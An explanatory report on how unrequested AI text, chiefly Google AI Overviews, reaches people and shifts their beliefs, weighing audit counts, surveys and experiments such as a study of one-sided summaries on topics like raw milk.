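# How AI search summaries influence the beliefs of people who never chose to consult AI

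## What does it mean to be influenced by AI without choosing to consult it?

A person with high blood pressure and a headache types "can I take ibuprofen with high blood pressure" into Google. Above the list of websites, there may be a few paragraphs that answer the question, with small links to their sources. The person never chose to consult an AI, but an AI model wrote those paragraphs just after they pressed enter. Google calls this kind of answer an AI Overview. It launched the feature in May 2024 and says it now reaches more than two billion people. Because of that reach, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Haofei Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) calls the feature arguably the most widely encountered use of generative AI.

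AI search summaries appear without being requested, whereas people open a chatbot such as ChatGPT on purpose. "Unrequested AI text" is AI-written text that reaches a reader who did not ask an AI for it. Besides search summaries, it includes companies' automated support replies and machine-written web pages. Whether it changes what people believe is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it seems.

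### How Google produces an AI Overview

Google shows an overview only on some searches, after its software assesses whether one would help. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should appear only where it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and often leaves them out of breaking news, where an answer can become outdated within minutes. It also tries to withhold them when the web has little good material, as with nonsensical questions. Health questions can get overviews, but Google says it holds the supporting sources to a higher standard.

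The company does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to infer them from audits, which send many queries to a system and examine the results. Haofei Xu et al. ran an audit on 55,393 trending searches in the United States in March and April 2026. They found that searches phrased as questions produced an AI Overview nearly seven times as often as other searches. So a search for "ibuprofen blood pressure" may return only links, while the full question returns an AI answer. They suggest that inexperienced searchers may get more AI text because they tend to write out their questions.

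To gather material for an overview, the software runs a batch of related searches alongside the one the person typed, a technique Google calls query fan-out. The guide for website owners that Google (2026) announced in May gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The extra searches might cover the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and how to prevent weeds. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, said on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal that the system splits the question into parts, retrieves results for each part and merges them into one answer. To be eligible for use in the overview, a page must already be in Google's index and able to appear as an ordinary result.

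As a result, an overview often draws on sources that are not among the search results listed beneath it. In the audit, 29.8% of the website domains that overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same search. Haofei Xu et al. take this as a sign that Google selects sources for overviews by a mechanism separate from its ranking algorithm. They may be right, but fan-out alone could explain much of the gap, because each extra search has its own top results and the audit compared the citations only with the results for the search as typed.

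A customized version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, then writes the answer from the retrieved pages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent things than if it relied only on what it learned in training. Errors are still possible because the model composes new sentences and can omit a condition. For example, if a page allows an occasional tablet but warns people on certain blood-pressure drugs, the summary could keep the permission and leave out the warning. Google's 2025 explainer says overviews generally don't "hallucinate" (make things up) in the way other AI products might, while its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that they "can and will make mistakes".

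Which Gemini model writes an AI Overview depends on the question and the date. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reports that Gemini 3 became the default in January 2026; before then, Google used it only for the most difficult questions. By November, Google was sending the hardest overview questions to a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. (AI Mode is Google's separate conversational search page.) An audit from spring 2026 therefore predates at least one important change to the product.

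The finished answer links to pages that are supposed to support it. Google keeps adjusting how these links look, and *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced the most recent changes in May. A statement is grounded if the cited pages support it, but that doesn't make it true. If a cited health site gives the wrong dose and the overview repeats it, the statement is grounded and still wrong. A true statement can also be ungrounded, as when it links to a page that never mentions it.

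Finally, the overview sits above the ordinary results and, in some layouts, above or beside the advertisements as well. Google has been giving it more room. Schoon (2026), in *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*, reported in August that the larger format was already in wide use. Long overviews still show only their opening until the reader presses "Show more". Haofei Xu et al. built a crawler that pressed that button every time. Readers presumably don't, so an audit done this way will record sentences that many people were never shown.

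### Search summaries, support replies and machine-written pages

Search summaries have the best documentation of the three channels, but the other two work differently enough that findings do not simply carry over.

Automated support replies are one example. A customer writes to an airline to ask about a refund, and software answers, usually in a chat window on the airline's own site. The customer meant to contact the airline, not an AI it had put in place to reply. The customer forms narrow, practical beliefs about whether a refund is due and the deadline for applying, based on information from the airline, which ought to know. The reply normally has no list of competing links underneath.

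Machine-written web pages are articles, product reviews, instructions and other text that someone produced with a model and published, with or without saying so. Gemini writes an overview in response to one search, whereas a web page exists before anyone looks for it, stays up for everyone, and appears to have an ordinary human author. Google's retrieval software can also use the page. Google accepts pages made with the help of generative AI if they meet its quality and spam rules, so an overview can summarize text that another model wrote.

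Chatbots fall outside this category, and so does AI Mode when a person opens it deliberately. Evidence about them can still help explain how people respond to AI text, but someone who has decided to consult an AI may read its answer differently from someone who was looking for a list of websites. A single search can involve both situations, because Google lets readers expand an overview and type a follow-up question, which takes them into AI Mode. At that point they have started consulting an AI, even if they hadn't planned to.

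### Three ways of not choosing

"Did not choose" covers at least three situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest case, the AI text is on by default. Google classes AI Overviews as a core feature of Search that users cannot turn off. A "Web" filter reduces the page to text links, but users can apply it only after searching, when the overview may already be on the screen. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Google plans to switch off AI tools in its student software from early 2027 unless an administrator turns them on, and that schools that ban AI will lose Google Search altogether because Google offers no version of it without AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google described the policy as "more choice, not less". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the company of using its monopoly power to force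 AI into public schools. Website owners have more control than readers, because Google has begun to let them keep their pages out of its AI search features, an option that *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) examined in August.

Default exposure still comes in degrees. Readers can use another search engine. Some like overviews and phrase their searches to get one, so for them the text is unrequested only in a technical sense. Other readers merely put up with the same text when it appears.

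Readers may also not notice that an AI wrote the text. Google labels the box "AI Overview," but some people may not read the label. Haofei Xu et al. say that many users may not realize a machine wrote the answer. This is plausible, but their audit examined search pages rather than people, so it didn't measure how many. This matters because a reader who mistakes the text for a quotation from a hospital's website has no reason to discount it the way they could if they knew an AI wrote it.

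Another kind of influence is second-hand exposure, which means learning a claim from a person or page that took it from AI-written text. Suppose the headache sufferer's sister reads the overview and passes on the advice by phone. He never saw a label and had no setting to change, and as far as he knows, the advice came from his sister. Whether any of these situations wrongs the reader is a moral question, separate from whether it changes the reader's mind.

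An episode with Apple's iPhones shows how the situations can combine even when the reader does not search. In late 2024 Apple offered a feature that used a small AI model on the phone to condense app notifications into a line or two. That December it reduced a BBC headline to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", as Willison (2024) recorded. Mangione, the suspect in the killing of a health-insurance chief executive, had not shot himself. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reports that the false line appeared alongside the BBC's logo. The feature also reduced a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested".

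The BBC complained that month. Apple replied in January that it would make the AI's role clearer. According to Silicon Republic, the planned changes included italic type for summaries, a warning that the feature was unfinished, and a way to disable it for individual apps from the lock screen. Critics thought this was not enough. In mid-January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, the BBC reported in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

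The feature was optional, so in one sense its users had chosen AI. But they had agreed to shorter notifications, not to getting their news from a language model, and the BBC's logo gave them good reason to think that the BBC had written the summary on their locked phone. Italics might have helped them notice that it hadn't, but nothing on Apple's list could have helped a colleague who only heard them repeat the "news".

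### From display to belief

Unrequested AI text influences someone only if it appears on their screen, they read it, and they believe it. The influence lasts only if they remember the text, and it spreads only if they pass it on. People drop out at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overview appears for 1,000 people, half of them read the relevant sentence, a fifth of those readers change their minds, and half of those still hold the new belief a month later. That leaves 50 people, and fewer who will repeat it to anyone.

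Different kinds of study bear on different steps, and evidence for one step is easily mistaken for evidence for another. An audit can establish what Google displayed, but not whether anyone believed it. Click records give some hint of whether people looked further, but a person who clicks nothing may have accepted the overview, ignored it, or given up. *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025) argues that overviews replace effortful evaluation with "a frictionless sequence of query, receipt, and tacit acceptance". This may be right, but it is an argument about how page design affects thinking. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and whether people accept the overviews in this way needs to be measured.

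The AI text also has to cause the belief. Someone who already thought ibuprofen was risky and then reads the same claim in an overview has not changed their mind. If the first ordinary link would have given a reader the same advice, the belief came from the search, and the AI added little. To measure the overview's influence, researchers need to know what the same people would have believed if they had seen the same page without it, which nobody can observe directly.

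Comparing people who happened to see an overview with people who did not is a poor way to measure its influence. The two groups typed different searches, and those who wrote out a full question may have known less about the subject to begin with. The standard remedy is to assign people at random to see the page with or without the overview. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, knowledge, trust in technology and everything else, including things the researchers did not think to ask about. Any later difference in belief then comes from either the overview or chance. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, by convention less than one time in twenty.

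What an experiment measures depends on what the comparison group sees. Comparing people who read the overview with people who read nothing measures how persuasive the text is, while comparing them with people who see ordinary search results measures what the overview adds to a normal search. The second is usually the more relevant question here.

Significance does not tell anyone whether a difference is big. For that, researchers report an effect size, often written *d*:

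*d* = (average of the group that saw the text − average of the group that did not) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Dividing the difference between two groups' averages by it makes studies that used different scales comparable. Suppose people rate the safety of ibuprofen from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.4 among those who saw the overview and 4.0 among those who did not, and a standard deviation of 2. Then *d* is 0.4 ÷ 2, or 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

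If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who saw the overview score above the other group's average, compared with 50% without it. At 0.5 the figure is about 69%. A small effect would be hard to spot in any one reader, but moving eight more people in every hundred above that average can add up when the audience is very large. The average doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people reversed their opinion while the rest stayed put. A *d* from a questionnaire completed straight after reading also covers the chain only as far as belief, so researchers have to ask people again later to find out what they remember.

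## How many people see AI answers they did not ask for?

Published figures on how often AI Overviews appear, and to how many people, differ partly because each team counted different things. Google counts its audience in billions, while researchers have found AI Overviews on between 14% and 67% of the searches they examined.

### Google's own count

Google's figure of two billion monthly users dates from July 2025. By June 2026 the total had passed 2.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). A monthly count includes each person once, whether they see one overview or two hundred, and presumably includes people who scroll straight past. The total is good evidence that overviews reach a large part of Google's audience, but it doesn't show how much AI text anyone reads.

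Google also reports more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode. *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* (Silva, 2026) notes that people often land in AI Mode by default, so the total mixes people who wanted an AI with people who didn't. Outsiders have no way to separate the two groups. Future counts may be even harder to interpret, because *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as becoming one product. If they merge, the number of people who see AI answers on Google will be about the same as the number who use Google.

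### Counting searches instead of users

Researchers outside Google usually measure the activation rate, which is the share of searches that produce an AI Overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* put it at 18%, based on 68,879 different Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing.

Pew had the search terms but not the pages Google had returned, so its researchers reran every search in April and recorded the results. Google's results can change from one week to the next, so the 18% is a reasonable estimate for the panel as a whole but not an exact record of what any one person saw.

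*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports overviews on about 42% of the searches that a group of active desktop Chrome users made in January and February 2026. This figure and the one from ten months earlier come from different groups of people and different methods, so comparing them doesn't establish that exposure more than doubled.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) measured growth by running the same 11,372 English-language queries in 2024 and 2025. The queries came from nine existing collections, including one of questions that people had put to Google and one from Microsoft. The researchers first ran them in October and November 2024, in the seven countries that then had AI Overviews. They repeated the searches in those countries around the start of September 2025 and added 236 more countries that autumn, for a total of 243. Because the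 queries stayed the same, any rise had to come from changes at Google, not from people typing longer questions.

In the United States, the rate on this fixed list rose from 42% to 67%. (The match with Agarwal and Sen's 42% is a coincidence.) If Pew's 18% had grown by the same proportion, it would have reached about 29% by early 2026. Growth may therefore explain very roughly half the gap between Pew's figure and Agarwal and Sen's. Differences in the people and the methods probably explain the rest.

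The biggest proportional increases came for types of search where overviews had been rare. In the seven original countries, the share of questions that returned an overview rose by half, to 74%. The share for navigational searches, which people type to reach a particular website, more than quadrupled, to 15%, and the share for shopping searches more than tripled. Someone who types a company's name to reach its site has not asked a question, so an overview shown for that search is clearly unrequested.

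Exposure also depends heavily on where a person lives. Aral and colleagues found AI overviews in 229 countries in 2025, up from seven. Most of those countries had exposure rates between 55% and 70%, but the rate was 7.4% in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had no AI overviews.

### Why the newest figure is the lowest

In the spring of 2026, Haofei Xu et al. found AI overviews on 13.7% of their 55,393 trending searches. The rate was low because they studied trending searches, not because Google had cut back on overviews.

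Haofei Xu et al. collected searches from Google's public list of trending topics every day for 40 days and ran each one from Virginia in a fresh browser with no history. A search trends when interest in it is high or rising fast, so the list is full of sports matches, celebrities and breaking news. Sports made up 51% of the sample and entertainment 15%. People who search for the names of two basketball teams mostly want the score, so Google has little reason to write them a long answer. Xu et al. acknowledge that the sample may not represent all of Google's traffic, particularly searches that are rare or not urgent. Some searches trended for days and entered the sample repeatedly, and removing the repeats raises the rate to 16.0%.

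A comparison from December 2025 supports this explanation. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found overviews on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries but on only 8.1% of trending ones, a sixfold difference due to the choice of list alone.

Phrasing accounts for much of the effect. Haofei Xu et al. found an activation rate of 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for everything else. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two:

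overall rate = (share of questions × 64.7%) + (share of other searches × 9.5%)

The overall rate of 13.7% is close to the 9.5% rate for non-questions because only 4,198 of the 55,393 searches, or about 8%, were questions. If half the searches had been questions, which had a rate of 64.7%, the overall rate would have been about 37% (0.5 × 64.7% + 0.5 × 9.5%), without Google changing anything.

The same formula can test how far phrasing explains the 67% rate that Aral and colleagues found in the United States. About two-thirds of their queries were questions. At Haofei Xu et al.'s two rates, that mix would produce an overall rate of about 46%, so phrasing accounts for around three-fifths of the gap between the two studies. Most of the rest probably comes from queries that were not questions. Roughly a third of these produced an overview across Aral and colleagues' seven original countries,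 against 9.5% in the trending sample. Trending names often lack the settled information that Google can summarize for a standing topic such as "symptoms of anemia".

The studies' figures are much closer for questions alone. AI answers appeared for 60% of questions in Pew's data, 64.7% in Haofei Xu et al.'s and 74% in Aral and colleagues' seven countries. The studies defined a question slightly differently and their dates differ, but a person who types a full question into Google now seems more likely than not to get an AI answer. Of the 35 trending searches that started with "can", 34 produced an overview, so the headache sufferer who began with "can I take ibuprofen" was especially likely to get one.

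Estimates of total exposure depend heavily on the rate used. Silva puts Google's traffic at more than five trillion searches a year. If 13.7% of them produced an overview, Google would display almost two billion overviews a day, and at 42% it would display nearly six billion. Both rates come from American searches, so they may not hold worldwide.

### From searches to people

An activation rate measures the share of searches that produce an overview, but the number of people exposed depends on how those overviews are distributed. Suppose 100 people make ten searches each, and 18% of the 1,000 searches produce an overview. All 180 overviews could go to 18 people who search only for answers to questions, while the other 82 see none. Or everyone could see one or two. The activation rate is 18% in both cases, but the share of people exposed is 18% in the first and 100% in the second.

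If overviews turned up at random, the chance of seeing at least one would climb quickly with use. For someone who makes *n* searches at an activation rate of *p*, it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At 18%, that comes to 63% after five searches, 86% after ten and more than 99% after thirty.

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* found that 58% of the 900 panelists saw at least one AI summary during March 2025. In a later analysis of the same panel, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) counted 91,121 visits to Google results pages by 647 people, an average of about 141 each. If summaries appeared at random, practically all 647 would have seen one, but only about 522 people did, or roughly four in five of those who used Google. Most of the others presumably searched very little or typed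 short searches, which seldom produce a summary. In Pew's data, only 8% of one- and two-word searches produced one, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more.

Well over half the panel had already seen an overview when the activation rate was 18%, so later growth in that rate cannot have doubled the number of people exposed. A rise to 42% would mostly mean the same people see overviews more often.

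In the same month, 13% of Pew's panelists sought out AI by visiting the website of a chatbot, image generator or similar tool. Search engines showed an AI summary to more than four times as many. The gap would be narrower if the data included chatbot apps, but Pew could record only what people did in a web browser.

### Covid and politics

How often AI summaries appear for a single subject can change abruptly. In Aral and colleagues' data, AI Overviews answered 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Their list contained only 74 Covid queries, so a different selection could change the exact percentages, but sampling does not explain a jump this large. The Covid overviews showed references only half the time, compared with 92% for other subjects.

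Aral and colleagues link the change to American politics. They say Google kept AI answers out of Covid searches while the Biden administration was pressing platforms to curb Covid misinformation. They say this changed "almost overnight" after President Trump, on the first day of his second term in January 2025, signed an order condemning the earlier policy.

This is an interpretation, and Aral and colleagues' data cannot confirm it. They took one measurement in autumn 2024 and the next in late summer and autumn 2025, so the change could have come in any month between, including before the order. Overviews also became more common on every other subject they tracked. The increase they report implies that the rate for other health queries in the original seven countries rose from 51% to about 72%, so the Covid rate ended up close to the rate for other health queries. That looks like the removal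 of a special restriction. Google may have removed it for political reasons, because Covid had stopped being a fast-moving emergency, or because it trusted its newer models more. Aral and colleagues cite no statement from Google that would show which explanation is right.

In Haofei Xu et al.'s sample, 7.5% of trending searches about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government produced an overview, both below the average rate. The researchers interpret these low rates as reflecting Google's stated caution about sensitive subjects, along with editorial choices that the company does not disclose. Google did not show the same restraint with health searches, 26.6% of which produced an overview.

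The low rate for politics could partly reflect how people search for politicians in the news, rather than the sensitivity of the topic, because the team's figures do not adjust for phrasing or length. Two-word searches, such as a person's name, made up 41% of the sample, and only 3.4% of them produced an overview. Sports searches also had a low rate, 9.8%, and Google is unlikely to consider sports too sensitive to summarize.

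Google treats full questions about politics very differently. Grossman and colleagues found that debate questions on controversial subjects often produced an overview, as did 93.8% of questions asking what a particular American politician is known for. Google therefore appears to be much more cautious about breaking news than about politics. A voter who types a senator's name during a scandal will probably see only links, but one who asks what the senator is known for will almost certainly see an AI answer.

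### How many people notice

Surveys measure what people remember seeing. In August 2025, 65% of American adults said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, including 45% who said often or extremely often, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Another 17% said rarely or never, and 13% were not sure. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 54% of people across six countries said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week.

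Other survey answers are harder to reconcile with the logs. In a July 2025 survey of 1,509 people by the polling company Verasight, 44% said they had seen a summary on "every or almost every" search in the past week, and 17% said they had seen one on about half. If these answers are accurate, the average person was seeing summaries on about half of all searches, compared with the 18% Pew had logged four months earlier.

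Some of the difference comes from growth between March and July, and some comes from weighting. A survey counts each person equally while a log counts each search equally, so people who type website names all day lower the logged rate. Verasight also asked about all search engines, whereas Pew's rate covers only Google. Memory probably inflates the survey answers too, because a block of text at the top of the page is easier to recall than the many searches that returned only links. Some respondents may also have counted Google's older "featured snippets", which are passages copied from a single website, not written by AI.

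*From apps to AI search* (2025), by the communications regulator Ofcom, reports that about 30% of searches in Britain show AI overviews and that 53% of adults surveyed say they see them often. These figures are compatible, since someone who searches four times a day at that rate would average more than one overview daily. Ofcom adds that in most cases people are not seeking the summaries out.

People may see a summary without reading it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026. Sixty percent said they read AI search summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. The question was whether they "ever read" them (Pew Research Center, 2026), so someone who had read a single summary could truthfully answer yes.

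This survey also gives a rough minimum for the share of people who read AI answers without ever choosing to consult an AI. About half of American adults never use chatbots. Even if every chatbot user were among the 60% who read summaries, the remaining readers, at least one American adult in ten, would be people who never use a chatbot. The true share is almost certainly higher, because some chatbot users will have said that they don't read the summaries.

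Older adults report seeing AI search summaries much less often than younger adults do. In the August 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 said they saw them often, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. College graduates were also more likely to say so than other adults (57% vs. 38%). Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) shows a similar age pattern, with 72% of adults under 30 saying they read the summaries and those aged 65 and over the least likely to say so.

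Older and less educated people may see more AI answers than they report in surveys. Haofei Xu et al. suggest that inexperienced searchers get more AI text, and the people who get the most may also be the least likely to recognize it. If so, surveys undercount exposure in the groups where it might matter most. But older people may also simply search less, or the suggestion about inexperienced searchers may be wrong. Separate surveys and logs can't show which explanation is right, so researchers would have to record what appeared on people's screens and then ask the same people what they had seen.

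Agarwal and Sen secretly hid AI overviews from some participants for two weeks. Afterward, more than 95% either reported no change to their search pages or were unsure. People could see summaries and still not notice when they disappear, but the result is a reason to doubt that people's recollections accurately reflect what they were shown.

### What the counts leave out

A person can read an AI overview without realizing that AI wrote it. The typical summary in Pew's data was 67 words long, short enough to skim before reaching the first link. That person's search counts toward the activation rate, but they may answer "no" or "not sure" when surveyed about seeing an overview, and they could still come away with a new belief. Eye-tracking could show where people looked, but not whether they realized the text was written by AI.

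Unrequested AI text also appears outside search. Pew's panel data covered only web browsers on devices registered for the study, so it missed phone apps and most work computers. In that data, 54% of panelists visited a page that mentioned AI on a major shopping site, often because the page carried an AI-written summary of customer reviews. Amazon, which 63% of panelists visited that month, puts these summaries on many of its products. Shoppers who read them see AI text they did not request, but counts of AI Overviews exclude this exposure.

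These figures all leave out second-hand exposure. When the headache sufferer's sister tells him what she read, Google records one user, an audit records one overview, and a survey might record one person who remembers reading it, but none of them records him. Pew Research Center lists people's "day-to-day interactions with others" among the things its browsing data could not capture.

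## Do search summaries change what readers believe?

A summary that takes a side can shift readers' opinions modestly toward that side, for at least a few minutes. The best evidence comes from *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), in which Yiwei Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results and then asked for their opinions. (Haofei Xu et al., who measured how often overviews appear, are a different team.) The study compares people who saw an AI summary with people who saw the same results without one, so it measures what an overview adds to an ordinary search.

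### What the participants saw

The team recruited participants in April 2025 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and matched them to the American population on age, sex and political affiliation. The team randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified (GMO) foods. The page showed the results of a neutral search, such as "what should I know about raw milk?"

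Every page on a subject listed the same twelve results. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. The order was random, and the web addresses were invented so that nobody would trust a result because it came from a famous site.

Four-fifths of the participants also saw an "AI Overview" of about 100 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written it from the listed results, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. One raw-milk summary said the milk could help people who are lactose intolerant and might protect children from asthma. The other warned of *E. coli*, paralysis and kidney failure. Some people saw the summary at the top of the page, and others in the middle of the results.

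Readers of a summary therefore had the opposing case on the same page. The summary gave them no facts that the control group lacked, but it presented one half of the page as more important.

Afterward, participants rated drinking raw milk (or another topic, if they had read about that instead) on three six-point scales: bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. The average of the three was their attitude score. They also said how likely they were to do it themselves and whether they supported a related policy. Half finished the study in under five minutes.

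### How far opinions moved

People who saw no summary averaged 3.43 on the attitude scale, just below its midpoint of 3.5. Benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.375 points and harm summaries lowered them by 0.398, both effects of about *d* = 0.25.

One way to picture a *d* of 0.25 is to pick a random person who read a benefit summary and a random person who saw only links. If the summary did nothing, the first person would be the more favorable of the two half the time. If ratings follow a bell curve, the actual chance is:

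Φ(*d* ÷ √2) = Φ(0.25 ÷ 1.41) ≈ 57%

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The summary changes the odds from 50–50 to 57–43. Yiwei Xu et al. asked for opinions only once, after people had seen the page, so they could not tell whether everyone's opinions shifted a little or a few people's shifted a lot.

People who read opposite summaries differed by about 0.77 points, or half a standard deviation. This is probably the more relevant number for anyone worried about a search company picking a side, because it measures the effect of the slant.

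The results for intentions and policies are weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The table gives each summary's effect compared with no summary, in points on the six-point scales. An effect is statistically significant if its *p* value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.375 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.398 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Intention | +0.146 (*p* = 0.146) | −0.347 (*p* = 0.001) |
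| Policy support | +0.063 (*p* = 0.493) | −0.340 (*p* < 0.001) |

Harm summaries changed readers' attitudes, intentions and policy support. Benefit summaries changed attitudes, but their effects on intentions and policy support were small enough to be due to chance. The paper still reports all three hypotheses as supported because the researchers tested the two kinds of summary jointly. A joint test like this shows whether at least one kind differs from the control page, so the harm summaries alone can produce a positive result. The researchers had registered a plan to compare each kind with the control separately, and they disclose and defend the change.

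Yiwei Xu et al. also did not establish that harm summaries persuade better than benefit summaries. The difference between their effects was not significant for intentions (*p* = 0.273) or policy support (*p* = 0.097). The benefit summaries may have had no effect on these outcomes, or one too small for the experiment to detect.

The policy statements proposed restrictions, for example that "The sale of unpasteurized or raw milk should be restricted". A harm summary should raise support for a restriction, yet the reported policy score fell. This makes sense only if the team reversed the scale before the analysis. It presumably did, but the paper's description of the measure doesn't mention it.

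### Top of the page or middle

Placement affected attitudes, but the experiment detected no effect of placement on intentions or policy support. When each type of summary was tested separately, only the harm summaries had a significantly stronger effect on attitudes at the top.

Google puts its overviews at the top, so the results for that position are the closest to real life. Based on the averages that Yiwei Xu et al. report, a summary at the top shifted attitudes by 0.46 points toward benefits or 0.51 toward harms, an effect size (*d*) of roughly 0.3. A summary in the middle shifted them by about 0.3 points in either direction.

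A summary at the top of the page had an effect more than 50% larger than one in the middle, and the team's preferred explanation is anchoring, the tendency to lean too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. People overlooking a summary among the links can't explain a gap that large, since about 78% of those with a summary at the top said they had noticed and read it, against 73% of those with one in the middle.

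### Who moved most

People who were less familiar with the subject were easier to persuade of its benefits. For each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale, the benefit summary's effect on attitudes shrank by 0.19 points, so a two-point difference in familiarity changed the effect by about as much as its average size. Familiarity did not reliably reduce the effect of harm summaries.

Trust in AI had the opposite effect. Each extra point of trust added 0.25 points to the benefit summary's effect on attitudes. With harm summaries, trust did not reliably change the effect on attitudes, but it did strengthen the effects on intentions and policy support.

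These results are exploratory, and participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page. Someone the summary had just persuaded might report more trust in AI because of it, which would make trust look like a cause of persuasion when it was partly a result.

A later experiment found the opposite about trust in AI. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested opinions on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants used an AI-supported search with slanted results, so the findings apply more to AI that people consult than to overviews. The slant had a strong effect, and a flattering tone added a smaller one. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were harder to sway, which agrees with the familiarity result. People with more prior trust in AI were also harder to sway, while those who held the "machine heuristic", roughly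 the belief that machines are objective and accurate, were easier to sway.

Perhaps "trust in AI" groups together people who have used it enough to know how it tends to behave and people who assume a computer has no opinions. Neither experiment can settle this. For now, the evidence that people are more open to influence on unfamiliar subjects is stronger than the evidence for any claim about trust.

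### Did people have to notice the AI?

About a fifth of the participants, 387 people, gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. Those who had seen a summary but said they hadn't are the most relevant here, because they resemble searchers who read an overview without realizing where it came from. The summary's label was in small type. One participant later wrote to the team that they had answered "no" by mistake because they were busy judging the content.

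Yiwei Xu et al. give no separate result for these people. They report only that the pattern stayed the same after they excluded everyone who had answered wrongly, including people in the control group who imagined a summary. With those people excluded, the summaries explained slightly more of the variation in attitudes, 5.9% instead of 5.2%. This hints that the excluded people's attitudes changed less than the others' did, but it falls far short of showing that they didn't change at all.

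The average effect may also understate the effect on readers, because it includes people who did not read the summary. Of the 1,608 people with a summary on their page, 1,214, or about 75%, said they had noticed and read it. If the summary changed only these readers' minds, the benefit summary moved them by about half a point (0.375 ÷ 0.75), with a *d* of about 0.34. If the others absorbed some of the text without noticing the label, the effect on readers was smaller than that.

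Research on writing software suggests that people can be influenced without noticing. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* includes the abstract of an experiment in which people wrote with an AI assistant that offered slanted suggestions. Their opinions shifted toward the assistant's position. Most were unaware of the bias or its effect on them, and warning them about it did not help. However, they were using an AI tool, and writing slanted sentences may be more persuasive than reading them.

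### How far the result carries

The main reason not to apply these numbers directly to Google is that the researchers deliberately made every summary one-sided. An overview that says raw milk carries serious risks and few proven benefits, or that lays out both sides of a dispute, might move people less or pull them toward the middle. The *d* of 0.25 is an estimate for slanted summaries, and the effect of overviews as a whole depends on how many are slanted.

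Models can introduce a slant without being told to, though. When University of California San Diego researchers had language models summarize product reviews, more than a quarter of the summaries changed the tone, for example from mixed to positive. According to TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds*, 70 people then read either the original reviews or the summaries. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. (UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.) The sample was small. The summaries also replaced the reviews instead of appearing above them, so the effect on a shopper who sees both is probably smaller.

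Some of the study's conditions also favored the summary. Participants were paid to look at the page and spent an average of about a minute and a half on it. They couldn't click on anything, so a skeptical reader couldn't open the article that contradicted the summary. Yiwei Xu et al. mention a later study of theirs, then under review, that used clickable results and should show how much being able to click matters.

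The experiment also gave everyone a neutral question, while people often type their suspicions into the search box. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies of this habit on Google, ChatGPT and other tools. They found that people's prior beliefs shape their search terms and that the narrow results then limit how much they reconsider. In one experiment, described by the British Psychological Society, people assigned to search for "Nuclear energy is good" ended up more positive about it than those assigned "Nuclear energy is bad".

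An overview for "why is raw milk dangerous" will mostly reach people who already think it might be. It may harden their opinion instead of changing it, and an experiment that assigns everyone the same neutral question can't detect that. Aral and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people used AI search tools and report that an opinionated tone tends to reinforce the view a person already held.

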